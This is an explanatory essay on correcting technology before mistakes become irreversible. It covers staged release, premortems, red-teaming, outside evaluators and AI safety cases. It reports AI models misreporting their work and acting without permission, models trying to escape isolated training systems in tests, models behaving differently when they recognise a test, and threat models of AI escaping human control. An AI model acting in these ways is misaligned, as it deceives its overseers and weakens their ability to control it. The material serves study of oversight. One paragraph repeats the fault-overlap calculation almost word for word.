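Even without a sudden disaster, a technology can become hard to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. An office can create a smaller version of this problem if it adopts an AI system and loses the staff who could do the work without it.

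Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose faults they could detect early and correct cheaply, not to avoid new technology. His dilemma is therefore partly an argument for trial and error, as long as people can still act on what they learn.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this would not work for AI much more capable than humans. Their argument is roughly as follows.

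1. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower humanity.
2. What matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough.
3. No test fully reproduces those conditions, so methods that worked earlier may fail.
4. If they fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

The first critical attempt therefore has to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Summer Yue, by contrast, could still run to her computer to intervene after her test misled her.

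OpenAI would answer that progress is gradual, so each model gives useful evidence about the next. Failures of weaker models, such as those in July, can also serve as warnings. This is good reason to expect some learning before the critical attempt, but ability can rise gradually and still pass the point at which people can no longer reverse a failure. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman more recently argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

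### A staged release

Suppose an AI health app has a fault that harms one user in 500. If the company gives the app to a million people on the same day, it will harm about 2,000 of them. If it gives the app to 1,000 people first, the chance that at least one is harmed is:

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.865

The first stage therefore reveals the fault 86.5% of the time and harms two people on average. The other 13.5% of the time, the company sees no harm and releases the app to the remaining 999,000 people, harming about 1,998. The average harm under this plan is:

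2 + 0.135 × 1,998 = 272

Most of that comes from cases where the first stage missed the fault by chance. A second stage of 10,000 people would almost certainly catch it.

| Release plan | Average number of people harmed |
|---|---|
| A million people at once | 2,000 |
| 1,000 people, then the rest | 272 |
| 1,000 people, then 10,000, then the rest | 5 |

The company also shouldn't conclude too much from a first stage in which no one is harmed. By the rule of three, seeing no harm among 1,000 users is still compatible with a harm rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million.

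These figures depend on three conditions, and the plan can fail if any one of them is missing.

The two-stage plan assumes that the fault is visible. Suppose only one harmed user in ten links the harm to the app and reports it. The chance of a report from the first 1,000 people falls to 18%, and the average harm under the plan rises from 272 to about 1,640. If the harm takes a year to appear and each stage lasts a month, the company will see no harm during either stage. More users wouldn't help, but a longer wait or a medical check of the first users might.

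A staged release is a safe way to find a fault only if the fault is survivable. Suppose the fault has the same one-in-500 chance of occurring with each user, but a single occurrence would release something nobody could stop, such as a dangerous virus made with the AI's help. The first stage still has an 86.5% chance of revealing the fault, but that is now the chance of a catastrophe. Starting with ten users would lower it to 2%, which is still far too high.

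**The fault is the same at small and large scale.** Suppose the fault harms one child in 100 and no adults. If a fifth of the eventual million users are children, it will harm 2,000 children. But if the first 1,000 users are all adults, the first stage can't reveal it. Choosing the first users at random from the people who will eventually use the app would solve this, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that occurs only when huge numbers of people use the app, such as sending them all to the same hospital.

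OpenAI's argument for learning from each release holds only if failures are survivable and small tests resemble real conditions. For AI much more capable than humans, Yudkowsky and Soares deny the first and doubt the second. Evidence that staged release works for health apps can't settle this disagreement.

A larger possible loss also requires a longer record of successful use to justify a release. If a release is worth B and its failure would cause a loss of L, the release is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is below about B/L. When the loss is a million times the benefit, the probability must be below one in a million, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. For large enough losses, the evidence has to come from something other than a record of successful use.

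### Forecasts from similar projects

One source of evidence is how similar projects turned out. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his team expected to finish a school curriculum in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how other teams had done, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

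People often ignore even their own past delays. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 55. The training that reduced overconfidence in Moore and colleagues' forecasting tournament included asking how often similar events had happened, though it covered other things too.

The forecast depends on which projects count as similar. A company will be reassured if it compares its next AI model with 20 earlier releases that did no serious harm, and worried if it compares the model with recent tests of highly capable agents. Someone who has already decided to release the model can choose the first comparison and present the result as objective. She can guard against this by asking a colleague to choose the comparison before either of them sees the figures.

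A disaster that has never happened has a rate of zero in any set of past cases. Planners can still count how often the failures that could lead to it have occurred, such as a supposedly sealed test environment having an open connection.

### Imagining the failure beforehand

In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. People may find it easier to raise a doubt this way than to oppose a plan their manager likes.

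In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. The study doesn't show that the lower confidence was more accurate, and a premortem on an excellent plan could leave a team underconfident.

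Asking for too many reasons can have the opposite effect. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker used the war between the British and the Gurkhas from Fischhoff's hindsight research. People who had to think of ten other ways the war could have ended showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. They found the longer list difficult and seem to have taken this as a sign that other endings were unlikely. A manager who asks one person for ten causes of failure may therefore convince that person that the project is safe. She would do better to ask five people for two causes each.

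The team should then design tests for the most serious causes, because writing down dangers can make people feel they have dealt with them.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a system fail before it can do harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolated systems where it trains AI.

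Tests can find a product's faults before users do and change the decision to release it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

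A test can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for, but comparing two teams gives some idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and all faults were equally easy to find, the total would be about:

(20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Suppose two teams inspect the same system separately. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with five in common. Multiplying 20 by 15 and dividing by five gives an estimated total of 60 faults. Together the teams have found 30 different faults, so about 30 remain. If they had ten faults in common, the estimated total would be 30, and with 25 found, only about five would remain. But a large overlap can also mean that the teams looked in the same places, as can easily happen when they share the same training and checklist, and then the estimate is much too low.

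AI models are also hard to test because they may recognise a test and behave differently during it. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and set limits on it. If a model behaves well only when it knows it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will make developers more confident without making the model safer.

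### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to want a product to pass, but this depends on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did.

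For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. This is unusually strong evidence that independent evaluation can improve judgement, and that evaluation independent only in name can seriously distort it. AI models are harder to assess than factory chimneys, so independence may be less effective in evaluating them.

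In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of groups but details OpenAI's limits on their work. METR will assess misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo has six people for four months, and can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

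Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but these terms give them much less. None of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. However, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

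Even a careful, honest report could make people overconfident if they take METR's assessment of one training run as approval of the whole company. The evaluators can reduce this risk by listing what they did not examine as prominently as what they found.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Other industries with dangerous equipment have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. A safety case changes the burden of proof that Brundage criticised, because the developer has to show that the system is safe before anyone else has to show that it isn't.

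On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before any advanced model starts or continues reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press.

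1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, keep the model isolated and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the training run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.
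5. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The company also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case.

The proposal covers only this stage of training, not the use or release of finished models. In November, OpenAI said it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before its public release.

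There is little direct evidence that safety cases improve judgement. The engineer Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The written dissent in OpenAI's proposal is a sensible response to this problem, although the dissenter also works for OpenAI.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the document repeated the assumption it was supposed to test.

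A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and its readers are 95% sure of each, they should be only 60% sure of the conclusion:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Calculations about layers of protection can also underestimate risk. Four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if a weakness that defeats all four is present 1% of the time, they will all fail together about 100 times as often.

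In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that companies should not rely on safety cases to decide when to slow down. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to make disputed judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and a company might carry on much as before with their approval. A company could also avoid awkward evidence by running fewer of the tests in which its models might misbehave.

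Even if auditors could recognise every dangerous release, they might do so too late. Westover compares this with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer had rightly withheld. But Westover accepts that stopping for too long would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

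Westover would rather have simple limits now, such as keeping any AI model less than six months old out of AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk. Such a limit may stop some safe work, but it applies without anyone first having to settle whether a particular model is dangerous. Altman and Brockman prefer capability thresholds, and companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each one. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for this measure. For the thresholds to be reliable, outside evaluators would need to be able to repeat the measurements.

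Companies can also slow down without waiting for a failure or a threshold. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.
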